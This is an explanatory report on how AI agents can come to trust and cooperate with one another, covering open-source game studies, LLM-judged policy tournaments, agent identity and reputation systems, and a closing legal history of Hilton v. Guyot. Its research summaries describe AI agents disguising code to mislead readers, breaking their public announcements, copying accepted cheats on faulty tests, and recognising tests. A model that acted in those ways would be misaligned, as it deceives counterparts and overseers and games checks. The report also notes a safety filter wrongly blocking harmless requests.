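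Agents may write code to mislead those who read it. In the Coin Game, one deceptive agent planned to copy its opponent's helper functions so that its own code would look "harmless and familiar", to add a decoy function, and to hide a routine that predicted the opponent's next move. But the finished program had no decoy, and anyone who traced the code could find the prediction routine.

In a separate test, DeepSeek-V3 agents that had not coordinated beforehand wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code. The programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases that followed mutual cooperation. Programs that required an exact match would almost certainly have defected. The similarity check may not explain all the cooperation, however, because the instructions also suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback.

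### Written policies instead of code

Other researchers have used language models to respond to an opponent's code. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a model reads the opponent's program and repeatedly improves a program to play against it. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses a similar method but can give the model a summary of how its opponents behave instead of their code.

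*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) has each player submit a short policy in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, has an endowment of 60 and either shares it equally or takes all of it. The recipient has no say. A language model judge reads both policies and decides what the dictator's policy requires. Every policy plays against every other policy and a copy of itself, in both roles.

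Glass assumes that each additional unit is worth less than the one before, and values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*). Keeping all 60 is worth ln 61, or about 4.11, and keeping 30 is worth ln 31, or about 3.43. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's value by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. Glass calls the ratio of the recipient's gain to the dictator's loss, about 5.07, the exchange rate. A policy gains by sharing with five more players if doing so persuades one more player to share with it.

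When two players meet once in each role, their combined payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 6.87 if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, that player gets 3.43 and the other 7.55. Sharing with someone who takes therefore yields only 0.68 less than if both take. With a stranger who might reciprocate, sharing has the higher expected payoff if the chance of reciprocation is above 1/5.07, or about 20 percent. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold was one third.

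### The nine policies

The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, made 81 decisions. The table shows whom each policy took from, how many shares it gave and received (including in the meeting with its own copy), and its total score.

| Policy | Shares with | Took from | Gave | Received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | anyone who would share with it | Selfish | 8 | 8 | 59.06 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | cooperators that are not generous to selfish policies | all but Mirror, Conditional cooperator and itself | 3 | 7 | 59.01 |
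| **Chivalry** | anyone who would share with an unconditional cooperator | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 5 | 7 | 57.65 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | policies that reciprocate | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 7 | 56.30 |
| **Anti-exploiter** | policies that seem cooperative or kind | Selfish | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
| **Universalizability** | policies whose copies would share with each other | Selfish | 8 | 7 | 55.62 |
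| **Intelligence** | policies whose decisions depend on the recipient in a complex way | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 6 | 52.86 |
| **Generous** | everyone | nobody | 9 | 5 | 48.08 |
| **Selfish** | nobody | everyone | 0 | 1 | 40.43 |

Mirror is a plain-English version of FairBot, and Cooperation coalition is close to Danielson's harsher rule. Mirror came first because every policy except Selfish shared with it. Cooperation coalition gave five fewer shares than Mirror, which saved it 3.38, but it lost a share from Chivalry worth 3.43, so Mirror finished 0.05 ahead. With an endowment of 56 instead of 60, a share received would have been worth slightly less than five shares given, and the same decisions would have put Cooperation coalition first.

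The policies that judged a recipient's general character were easier to exploit. Universalizability shares with a recipient if copies of that recipient would share with one another. Copies of Cooperation coalition would, so Universalizability shared with it and got nothing back. Mirror avoided this by basing its decision on how the recipient would treat Mirror itself. Gruson saw a similar ambiguity between general and specific reciprocity in the American Law Institute's draft.

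Neither unconditional policy, Selfish or Generous, was a sensible choice against these opponents. One policy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Cooperation coalition weakly dominates Selfish. Both get 7.55 from Generous and 4.11 from Selfish, but Cooperation coalition gets 6.87 from Mirror, while Selfish gets 4.11. Mirror weakly dominates Generous, since it does just as well with policies that share with both and loses less to those that exploit Generous. Six of the nine policies are weakly dominated by another, all except the top three.

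Weak dominance still allows a population made up entirely of Selfish, where nobody gains by switching to another policy. Glass argues that an author who thinks every policy has some chance of appearing would still avoid Selfish, because Cooperation coalition would have a higher expected score.

### Punishing generosity or protecting it

If everyone in a population shares, Generous does as well as Mirror, so it can spread. But as Generous spreads, a newcomer that always takes has more players to exploit. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry respond to this problem in opposite ways.

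Cooperation coalition takes from defectors and from anyone generous to them. This makes unconditional generosity unprofitable even when no defectors are present. Critch and colleagues had suggested that PrudentBot might have a similar effect.

Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat Generous, an unconditional cooperator. A policy that exploits Generous gains 0.68 from each Generous player but loses 3.43 for each Chivalry player that withholds a share in response. Exploitation therefore yields a net gain only when Generous players outnumber Chivalry players by more than about five to one.

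The two policies therefore punish each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, so Chivalry takes from Cooperation coalition. Cooperation coalition counts any policy that doesn't share with it as selfish, so it takes from Chivalry. Both are meant to reward cooperation and deter defection, yet each gets 4.11 instead of 6.87.

To see which approach would prevail, Glass simulated populations in which a policy's share at each step depended on how well it had just done. With strong selection, 2,000 random starting mixes led to two stable outcomes:

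- In 79.6 percent of cases, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator ended up with about a third of the population each, and Generous all but disappeared.
- In the other 20.4 percent, Generous survived with 16.8 percent of the population, alongside Mirror, Chivalry, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability.

The protective outcome occurs only if Chivalry starts well ahead of Cooperation coalition. From an even start, Cooperation coalition earns 0.15 more per encounter, and selection in the simulation is strong enough to make it about 20 times as common as Chivalry after one step. The percentages apply to starting points drawn uniformly at random and are not estimates of what real agents would do.

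Overall welfare is only 0.3 percent lower in the outcome that protects the most generous policy than in the other outcome. The two sides lose far more by fighting each other than either would by giving way. Glass also tried adding authors who cared about everyone's total welfare. When they made up about 11 percent of the population and the rest cared only about their own payoffs, the protective outcome was no longer stable.

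### When the result reverses

Cooperation wins in this game only if half the endowment is worth more than half as much as the whole. If it is worth less, the dictator loses more by sharing than the recipient gains (an exchange rate below 1), and two players who share with each other do worse than two who take. In the most extreme case Glass tested, Selfish took over 91 percent of the population.

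Glass notes that only someone who prefers gambles to sure things would value a fixed sum that way. In the more realistic borderline case, a company might value every dollar equally, at least for small amounts. Sharing 60 would then just move 30 from one company to another with no overall gain, so cooperation would lose its advantage. Deals that create value, such as an exchange of useful datasets, don't depend on this assumption about how companies value money.

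The protective outcome becomes stable only at higher stakes, when the exchange rate is above 4. This requires an endowment of more than 25.6.

### How much depends on the field and the judge

The ranking depended on which policies were included. Without Chivalry, the same decisions would have put Cooperation coalition 2.7 points ahead of Mirror. Glass acknowledges that no policy or program can be best against every possible set of opponents.

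The finding that conditional cooperation does well may be more robust than the ranking. Duclaux and colleagues repeated their population simulations with four overlapping sets of programs. Every simulated population reached full cooperation with three of the sets, and 97.5 percent of populations did with the fourth.

Glass's tournament also relies on the judge to decide what happens when Mirror meets its own copy. Each shares if the other would, so both sharing and both taking are consistent with their policies. Mirror's text has no way to resolve this ambiguity, whereas FairBot uses Löb's theorem and the *ε*-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates without checking.

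The judge chose sharing. In a published example, it compared Mirror to tit-for-tat and reasoned that a reciprocal policy is cooperative by nature. Glass defends this reading as what the policy's author most likely intended, which seems fair. Still, the cooperation depends partly on how the judge interprets policies. In the tournament, one model interpreted both policies. Two companies would probably each use their own model, and if one model chose sharing and the other chose taking, the company that shared would be exploited.

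Glass had two other models decide the same 81 cases to see how much the choice of judge mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original judge in 79 of them (97.5 percent) and Claude Fable 5 in 78 (96.3 percent). In eight cases involving Chivalry, Fable's cybersecurity filter wrongly blocked the request and Claude Opus 4.8 decided instead. Such an error could presumably prevent a deal even when the policy is harmless.

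All the disagreements concerned borderline judgments, such as whether a policy was too generous to defectors. One of these could change the winner. The judges disagreed, for example, about how Chivalry and Conditional cooperator should treat each other. If Chivalry had shared with Conditional cooperator and nothing else had changed, Conditional cooperator would have risen from fourth place to first, with 59.73 points. The nine policies were also short, about 500 words in total, and their writers had reason to make them clear. A company's real policy could be much harder to interpret.

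The judge applied only policies that others had written, so the tournament doesn't show what language models would choose for themselves. Glass suggests adding published policies to the benchmark of Tewolde and colleagues, in which recent models always defected in single meetings. That would test whether the models defect because they lack information about the other player.

### How legible a counterpart must be

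Duclaux and colleagues measured how much information programs need about each other before cooperation can work. In their experiments, a program receives a signal about which of eight programs it is facing. It cooperates if the opponent is likely enough to be one it would cooperate with. The researchers score the signal from 0 (it reveals nothing about the opponent's identity) to 1 (it reveals the identity completely).

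When programs required a probability of at least 80 percent, a signal of 0.47 led only to mutual defection, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50 percent, a signal of 0.14 was enough. Programs that demanded certainty needed complete information. A cautious agent therefore avoids some exploitation but may be unable to cooperate with anyone until other agents become much easier to read. The exact thresholds depend on an assumption the researchers made about an unsolved question on proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerged when signals were informative, but not at a single threshold.

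Language models can respond to weaker evidence than this. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0 percent and switched to full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a similarity of 80 percent but not at all above that.

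Kundu and colleagues explain the general pattern with a model in which the other player makes the same change of strategy as you with probability *b*. With the payoffs used in this report, a player who starts defecting with probability *d* then averages

3 + (2 − 3*b*)*d* − *bd*².

If *b* is at least 2/3, this is never more than 3, so neither player has a reason to stop cooperating.

That reasoning requires a meaningful similarity score, but some models cooperated without one. Three cooperated at least some of the time when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores based on random noise. When models read another model's reasoning and judged the similarity themselves, they consistently rated it high and cooperated more reliably. A defector could exploit such a model by giving it a high similarity score or reasoning that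 resembles its own.

### Whether agents carry out their stated policies

In Glass's tournament, no player can publish one policy and follow another, because the judge applies the published text. Outside the game, someone would have to check that the published policy is the one running. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if players who don't randomize could each secretly substitute a different program, mutual defection would again be the only stable outcome.

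Language models often don't do what they announce. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each. Before every move, the agents wrote a private plan and made a non-binding public announcement. Claude Opus 4.6 always did what it announced in a game that rewards everyone according to the lowest effort in the group. Llama-4-Maverick broke its announcements 98.6 percent of the time in a game about going to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. Where agents broke their announcements most often, their private plans had already described the switch in more than 90 percent of cases.

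A model's honesty could vary widely between games. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3 percent of its announcements in the effort game but 96.7 percent in a game where diners who split a restaurant bill are tempted to order expensive meals. A good record in one setting would therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

In the restaurant game, however, the Llama agents broke their announcements by cooperating. They announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off. In groups that combined different models, some agents treated announcements as binding and others ignored them. The resulting gaps in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

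A contract can make it harder to depart from a stated policy. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate in a board game where players often need each other's colored chips to reach their goals. In one version, software turned the agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically, and a player who couldn't hand over the chips it owed scored zero. In another, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model reread the negotiation at each turn to decide whether it covered the proposed move. The researchers found that contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading. Both versions relied on a platform that controlled the players' chips. Agents from rival companies would have to agree on such a platform before they could trust each other's contracts.

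## Judging a deployed agent by its record and credentials

A company may keep its agent's code and instructions private, or use a model too complex for anyone to read. Other agents then have to judge the agent by its past behavior and its credentials, such as a signed identity, customer ratings or proof of which software it runs.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Past conduct is harder to interpret when agents make mistakes. When two agents play tit-for-tat, a single mistake starts a run of alternating retaliation. If each makes the wrong move 1 percent of the time, the run lasts about 50 rounds on average before another mistake ends it, and that mistake is as likely to leave both defecting as both cooperating.

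This is why their average falls to 2.25 points over a long game. They spend half their rounds alternating, a quarter both cooperating and a quarter both defecting, which gives ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25. Each cooperates only 50 percent of the time. Making mistakes rarer doesn't help in the long run, because the mistakes that end a bad spell become rarer too.

The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. In 1992 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population of 100 strategies that respond to the other player's last move. Strategies close to unconditional defection spread first, then one close to tit-for-tat, and finally a more forgiving version took over. This strategy, generous tit-for-tat, always returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability

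*q* = min{1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), (*R* − *P*)/(*T* − *P*)}.

Here *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation (3), *P* for mutual defection (1), *T* for defecting against a cooperator (5) and *S* for cooperating with a defector (0). The two terms equal 1/3 and 1/2, so the strategy forgives one defection in three.

The first term is the highest *q* at which a partner can't expect to gain by defecting just once. The partner gains 2 immediately, then loses 3 in the next round if generous tit-for-tat retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. The expected loss, 3(1 − *q*), must be at least 2, so *q* can be no higher than 1/3. The second term is the limit for constant defection, which earns an average of 1 + 4*q* and would beat steady cooperation if *q* were above 1/2. The *ε*-grounded FairBot has the same limit of 1/3 on its unconditional cooperation.

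With mistakes in 1 percent of moves, two generous players cooperate about 97 percent of the time and average 2.97 points a round. Generosity leads to a worse result against an unconditional defector, who gets 2.33 points a round while the generous player gets 0.67.

A generous player doesn't need to know whether a defection was an accident, because an opponent gains nothing by defecting deliberately. But the right amount of forgiveness depends on the payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator earned 6 instead of 5, the formula would give *q* = 0, and any forgiveness would let others exploit the player. An agent that handles many kinds of deals would need to adjust its forgiveness to each.

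### How language models respond to a partner's moves

Tit-for-tat and its generous version influence only partners that respond to their moves. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with five commercial models in 10,000 prisoner's dilemma games of ten rounds each. Each model played only against itself. The researchers varied the prompt's language (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese or Arabic), the size of the payoffs, and whether a one-line instruction described each agent as cooperative or selfish.

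They split the models' behavior into three parts:

- **Reciprocity** is how much more often an agent cooperates after its partner has cooperated than after its partner has defected.
- **Persistence** is how much more often it cooperates after cooperating itself than after defecting.
- **Matching** is how much more often it cooperates after the two made the same move than after they made different ones.

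A perfect tit-for-tat player scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on the other measures. The win-stay, lose-shift strategy keeps its move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one, so it scores 1 on matching alone.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.172 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.053 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 0.169 | 0.573 | 0.020 |
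| **Qwen3 235B-A22B** | −0.095 | 0.749 | −0.085 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 0.189 | 0.690 | 0.007 |

Every model's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's, although for Claude the difference was small. Qwen cooperated slightly less after its partner had cooperated. Han and colleagues also compared each game with four textbook strategies. Of the games they labeled closest to tit-for-tat, 94.6 percent matched none of the four exactly.

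High persistence makes an agent's record more useful for predicting its next move, but it also makes retaliation less effective. But some of the persistence may come from combining different kinds of games. An agent that always cooperated under one persona and always defected under the other would score 1 on persistence without reacting to its own last move. The models also knew that the tenth round was the last, which weakens the incentive to reciprocate.

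A good record may not carry over to larger or smaller deals. Multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged, but it changed how often each of the five models cooperated. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27.4 to 91.0 percent, and Claude's from 37.1 to 45.2 percent. The effect of payoff size also varied with the prompt's language, by a factor of about two within each model. Han and colleagues don't attribute this to language alone, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the model to maximize a reward.

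The personas were an even worse guide. When no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish than if told they were cooperative. Qwen and Grok did so at every payoff size. This may be partly because the prompt described a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect might be one who confesses. But that wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini followed the persona as intended when the payoffs were larger.

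### Records of how an agent treated others

In the benchmark of Tewolde and colleagues, records of how an agent had treated others were less effective at producing cooperation than repeated play. The benchmark also included two arrangements that don't require players to judge each other's history. One was a mediator, a third party that players can let choose for them. The mediator follows a published plan that depends on who else has delegated. The other was a contract that sets payments between players based on what they do. The models proposed and voted on the terms of both.

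Contracts scored 0.801 and mediators 0.695, both better than repeated play. In a simulated population where the more successful models became more common, the score for repeated play rose from 0.587 to 0.992. These scores count only the players' own payoffs, so they leave out any harm that cooperation between agents can do to people outside the arrangement.

A more detailed record could help by showing whether an agent that defected in its last game was exploiting a cooperator or punishing a defector. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tried a version that also showed how the agent's past partners, and those partners' own partners, had behaved. The score was 0.227, compared with 0.321 for the simpler record, although the margins of error overlap. Showing fewer past rounds was associated with more cooperation, perhaps because the models handle long histories badly.

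The models punished bad records but didn't reward good ones. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Partners without records appeared only in the first round, so part of this difference may come from cooperation declining as the game went on. Still, a good record has limited value for an honest agent if its counterparts respond this way.

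### Cheating that spreads by imitation

An agent's behavior can also change with the other agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code anyway.

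When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The other agents were imitating the teammate's cheating rather than retaliating for it, since it did them no harm and their own cheating did not punish the teammate. Among agents working alone, seeing an anonymous example of cheating raised the number of cheaters from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the example to a teammate made no difference. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission and that the example also shows them a method that succeeds where honest work fails.

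Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbors, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. Three rounds after cheating began to spread, 12 percent of agents were cheating in networks with warnings and 30 percent in those without.

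Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The effect also depended heavily on what was in an agent's current conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell from 70 to 39 percent. Two copies of the same model can therefore behave differently because of what each has recently seen, so one copy's record may not apply to another.

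### Signed identities

A record is useful only if a counterpart knows that it belongs to the agent it is dealing with. One system for identifying agents is A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol that Google published in April 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it, says that more than 150 organizations support it. An A2A agent publishes a file called an agent card at a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must list the agent's name, version, skills and capabilities. Provider details and a digital signature are optional.

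To sign a card, software puts the card's contents into a standard order and format, so that differences in layout don't affect the signature, and then signs the result with a secret key. The other side checks the signature with the matching public key, which it can download from an address given in the signature, as the Agentic AI Foundation describes.

A valid signature on an agent's card proves that the card came from whoever holds the secret key and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the card is accurate or that the agent will cooperate. The software vendor API7 points out in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* that the recipient still needs a policy on which signers to trust and how to handle revoked cards and keys.

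Signatures also don't stop an operator from abandoning a bad record by taking a new key and name. If strangers receive cooperation by default, an agent that defects and then changes its identity gets 5 in every meeting, minus the cost of the new identity, while an honest agent gets 3. A new identity would have to cost more than 2 to make this unprofitable. If strangers have to earn trust first, a defector gains less by discarding a bad record, but agents also wrongly refuse honest newcomers.

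### Accountable operators

A name is more useful if it leads to someone a court can hold responsible. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to the agent or its actions. The paper compares this to license plates, which connect cars to drivers. The identity need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and reveal it only when necessary, such as for legal action.

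Binding can change what an agent's operator stands to gain, though it doesn't show what the agent is disposed to do. Under the usual payoffs, defecting gains an agent at most 2 points. If the operator expects to pay more than 2 in damages, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other side does. If victims can trace and successfully sue only one defector in ten, the damages must exceed 20 to have the same effect.

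Tracing an agent can be difficult now. People harmed by an agent can see what it did to them but have no direct way to connect it to its operator, as *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains. For example, a romance-scam agent may talk to hundreds of victims who each see only an invented persona.

Identity binding has its own weaknesses. Chan and colleagues warn that criminals can steal agent IDs and that leaks could expose users' personal information. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers. They conclude that binding may not suit every use of agents.

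### Ratings and transaction history

According to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), A2A helps agents find others that can handle a task, while a standard called ERC-8004 is meant to help them decide which agents to trust. ERC-8004 uses public blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls. One registry lists agents' identities, another stores ratings, and a third would hold independent checks of their work.

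*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all the identities and ratings on three blockchains from the system's launch in early 2026 until May 13.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Registered agents** | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| **Agents with a valid registration file and a live service address** | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| **Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task** | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
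| **Reviewers flagged as coordinated** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| **Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded from the same source. Shared funding suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, though many of the flagged groups also gave large numbers of agents the same scores and labels.

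The system forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so from another account. A rival can damage a good score just as easily, because the system accepts almost any number as a rating. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Manipulated ratings can therefore cause an agent to be wrongly refused as well as wrongly accepted.

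Capping ratings at 100 would prevent this trick but not the use of many fake reviewers. A median would be harder to manipulate than an average, since an attacker would need to control about half the ratings. The specification warns against counting every reviewer and leaves users to choose whom to trust. Xiong and colleagues note that the services needed to identify reliable reviewers don't exist yet.

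Someone could also buy a good reputation. Each ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer. The ratings stay with the identity, so a buyer could acquire both and run a different agent under the same name.

Payment records are better evidence because they show that money changed hands. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that blockchains can make specific claims like this one checkable but don't remove the need for trust. A payment doesn't show that the customer received good service, and an owner could pay its own agent through a second account. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the kind the researchers looked for.

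Even an honest history is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in deals much larger than those it covers. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could attribute to it.

### Attestation and certificates

A record is also less informative if the operator has since replaced the agent's model. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes that an agent's identity include its software version, along with its operator, permitted tasks and past behavior. The version on an A2A card is only the publisher's statement. Attestation would provide technical evidence of which program or model is running.

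The third ERC-8004 registry allows several ways to check an agent. A protected area of a computer chip can sign a digital fingerprint of the software loaded into it. A cryptographic proof can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model. Other parties can rerun the task and compare results, after putting up a deposit that they lose if they cheat. Xiong and colleagues found no working version of the registry on the three blockchains they studied, so none of these methods was available to users there.

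Attestation guards against a company publishing one program and secretly running another. If the agent is a short program like FairBot, its code may be enough to show how it will behave. For a language model, attestation proves only which model is running, and someone still has to find out how that model behaves. A counterpart could notice an update because the fingerprint would change, but earlier test results might no longer apply.

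The same model can also behave differently for different users. Chan and colleagues distinguish a model from an agent instance, which has its own user, memory, tools and history of interactions. An attestation that covers only the model would leave out any instructions to exploit strangers. To be informative, it would also need to cover the instance's instructions, which the operator may want to keep private.

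An independent auditor could help by certifying how an agent behaved in tests or whether a person reviews its actions. But the auditor may not do its job. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study they cite found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, which suggests that untrustworthy sites were more likely to seek certification.

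Even careful testing can fail if the agent recognizes the test. It can also fail when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, if the test leaves out the conditions that matter. An auditor who tested gpt-5.6-luna alone on Vaid's programming problems would have reported that it cheated 7 percent of the time. The same model, with a valid attestation, cheated 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate get away with cheating.

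## Hilton v. Guyot and why most American states dropped its test

A court judging whether another country would reciprocate can usually read that country's law. In Hilton v. Guyot (1895), the U.S. Supreme Court examined French law and ruled 5 to 4 that a French judgment was not final in the United States, because French courts would have re-examined an American one. Most American states later abandoned this reciprocity test.

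### A debt for gloves

*Hilton v. Guyot* began with unpaid bills. Charles Fortin & Co. made gloves in Paris and sold them to A. T. Stewart & Co., a New York firm with a storehouse and a buying agent in Paris. Between 1879 and 1882, Fortin sued Stewart five times in a Paris commercial court, and Stewart sued Fortin three times. The court combined the suits and awarded Fortin 660,847 francs. Both sides appealed, and the appeals court increased the award. With interest and costs, Stewart owed 1,008,783 francs, or $195,122.47.

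By then Stewart had closed its Paris business and had no property left in France, so Fortin's liquidator, Gustave Guyot, sued the firm's owners, Henry Hilton and William Libbey, in a federal court in New York.

Hilton and Libbey objected that the Paris judges were merchants and that Fortin had recently been one of them. Witnesses had not testified under oath, and the Americans could not cross-examine them. Hilton and Libbey also alleged that Fortin had submitted false accounts, and they offered to prove that French courts would not accept an American judgment without retrying the case. The trial judge excluded all this evidence and directed a verdict of $277,775.44, including further interest.

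Justice Horace Gray, writing for the Supreme Court's majority, dismissed the complaints about procedure because the Paris court had followed normal French practice. He did not decide whether there had been fraud. The outcome depended on how France treated foreign judgments.

Without a treaty, French courts would not enforce a foreign judgment until they had re-examined the whole dispute, and France had no such treaty with the United States. Gray could also point to an actual refusal. A French merchant named Holker had sued his American partner, Parker, in Paris, but the French courts sent the dispute to America. Holker won $529,949 in a federal court in Massachusetts in 1814. Parker had no property in America and was living in Paris, so Holker took the judgment there. The French courts told him to prove his claim again from the beginning, and France's highest court upheld that decision in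 1819. The refusal hurt a French citizen, and it meant that France would have failed a test based on precedent as well as one based on law.

Gray then reviewed the law of more than twenty other countries. Norway, Portugal, Greece, Monaco and Haiti re-examined foreign judgments as a matter of course, as France did. Most of continental Europe, along with Egypt, Mexico and much of South America, gave a foreign judgment only the effect that the country issuing it would give to their own judgments. Gray concluded that reciprocity had become the general rule and that American courts should follow it.

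The Court ordered a new trial of Guyot's claim, at which the French judgment would count as evidence of the debt but Hilton and Libbey could dispute it.

### The majority and the dissent

Gray denied that the Court was engaging in "retaliation upon one person by reason of injustice done to another". He argued that international law rests on reciprocity and that no statute or treaty required the United States to be more generous than other countries. He added that hardly any country except France would have treated this judgment as final.

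To the creditor, the ruling is hard to distinguish from retaliation, since it took away the benefit of a case Fortin's firm had won twice.

Chief Justice Melville Fuller, writing for the four dissenters, thought the French judgment should fall under the ordinary rule for American judgments, which stops parties from retrying a case they have had a fair chance to prove. Stewart had done business in Paris, taken part in the lawsuits and brought claims of its own. Fuller argued that Fortin could not have reopened the case in New York if Stewart had won, but the majority's rule let Stewart reopen it after losing. He also thought the government, not judges, should decide whether to retaliate against France.

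### What proved that Canada reciprocated

On the same day, Gray held in *Ritchie v. McMullen* that a Canadian judgment was final. James and George McMullen had sued Samuel Ritchie of Ohio in Ontario over a written contract. Ritchie's lawyers filed an answer there, but he apparently failed to appear at the hearing, and the Ontario court ruled against him.

Gray established law-based reciprocity with Canada in one sentence. He wrote that English law, which applied in Canada, would treat an American judgment as final in similar circumstances, and he cited four English cases and one from Ontario. He did not discuss expert testimony or say which side had to prove the point. One of the English cases concerned a Russian judgment that the debtor was allowed to challenge for fraud, so Gray evidently cited it for the general rule.

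Gray's survey in *Hilton* records that Germany's imperial court had refused to enforce an English judgment because English courts allowed debtors too many objections to German ones. The German court wanted foreign courts to accept German judgments as fully as German courts would accept theirs. Whether a country counted as reciprocating therefore depended partly on how exact a match the judge demanded.

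The two American rulings also had little to do with the quality of the original trials. The Supreme Court accepted the Canadian judgment as final even though the defendant had apparently missed his hearing, but it refused to treat the French judgment as final after a review by an arbitrator, a full hearing and an appeal.

### How the states abandoned the test

State courts did not have to follow *Hilton*. As Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2025) explains, federal and state courts at that time each developed their own version of the common law, the rules judges make through their decisions. New York's highest court rejected the reciprocity condition in 1926.

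The dispute was over goods that a French steamship line had carried from New York to Le Havre and handed over to people who presented only an office copy of the shipping document. The holder of the original documents sued in Paris, lost, and sued again in New York. The lower courts there relied on *Hilton* and disregarded the French judgment.

In *Johnston v. Compagnie Generale Transatlantique*, Pound (1926) wrote for a unanimous court that reversed the lower courts. He reasoned that the case concerned private rights, not relations between governments, and that a foreign judgment deserved respect because a competent court had honestly examined the facts, however that court's country treated American judgments. He called most of Gray's opinion in *Hilton* "magnificent dictum", meaning remarks that did not bind other courts. New York had always let debtors challenge foreign judgments for fraud,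 so the alleged fraud in *Hilton* would have been enough to decide that case.

The man trying to escape the French judgment had chosen the French court himself, whereas *Hilton* concerned a judgment against an American defendant. Ballard (2006), in *Turnabout Is Fair Play*, an article in favor of reciprocity, points out that Pound's court could therefore have distinguished *Hilton* without rejecting its rule. Ballard also repeats a suggestion that New York wanted to attract foreign investors by enforcing their judgments. That may be so, but Pound does not mention investment.

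For the next twelve years, a French judgment could be final in New York's state courts but open to dispute in a federal court there. The Supreme Court removed the basis for this difference in *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), which held that there is no federal general common law. The Court has never expressly applied *Erie* to foreign judgments, but federal courts now assume that they must follow state law on the subject.

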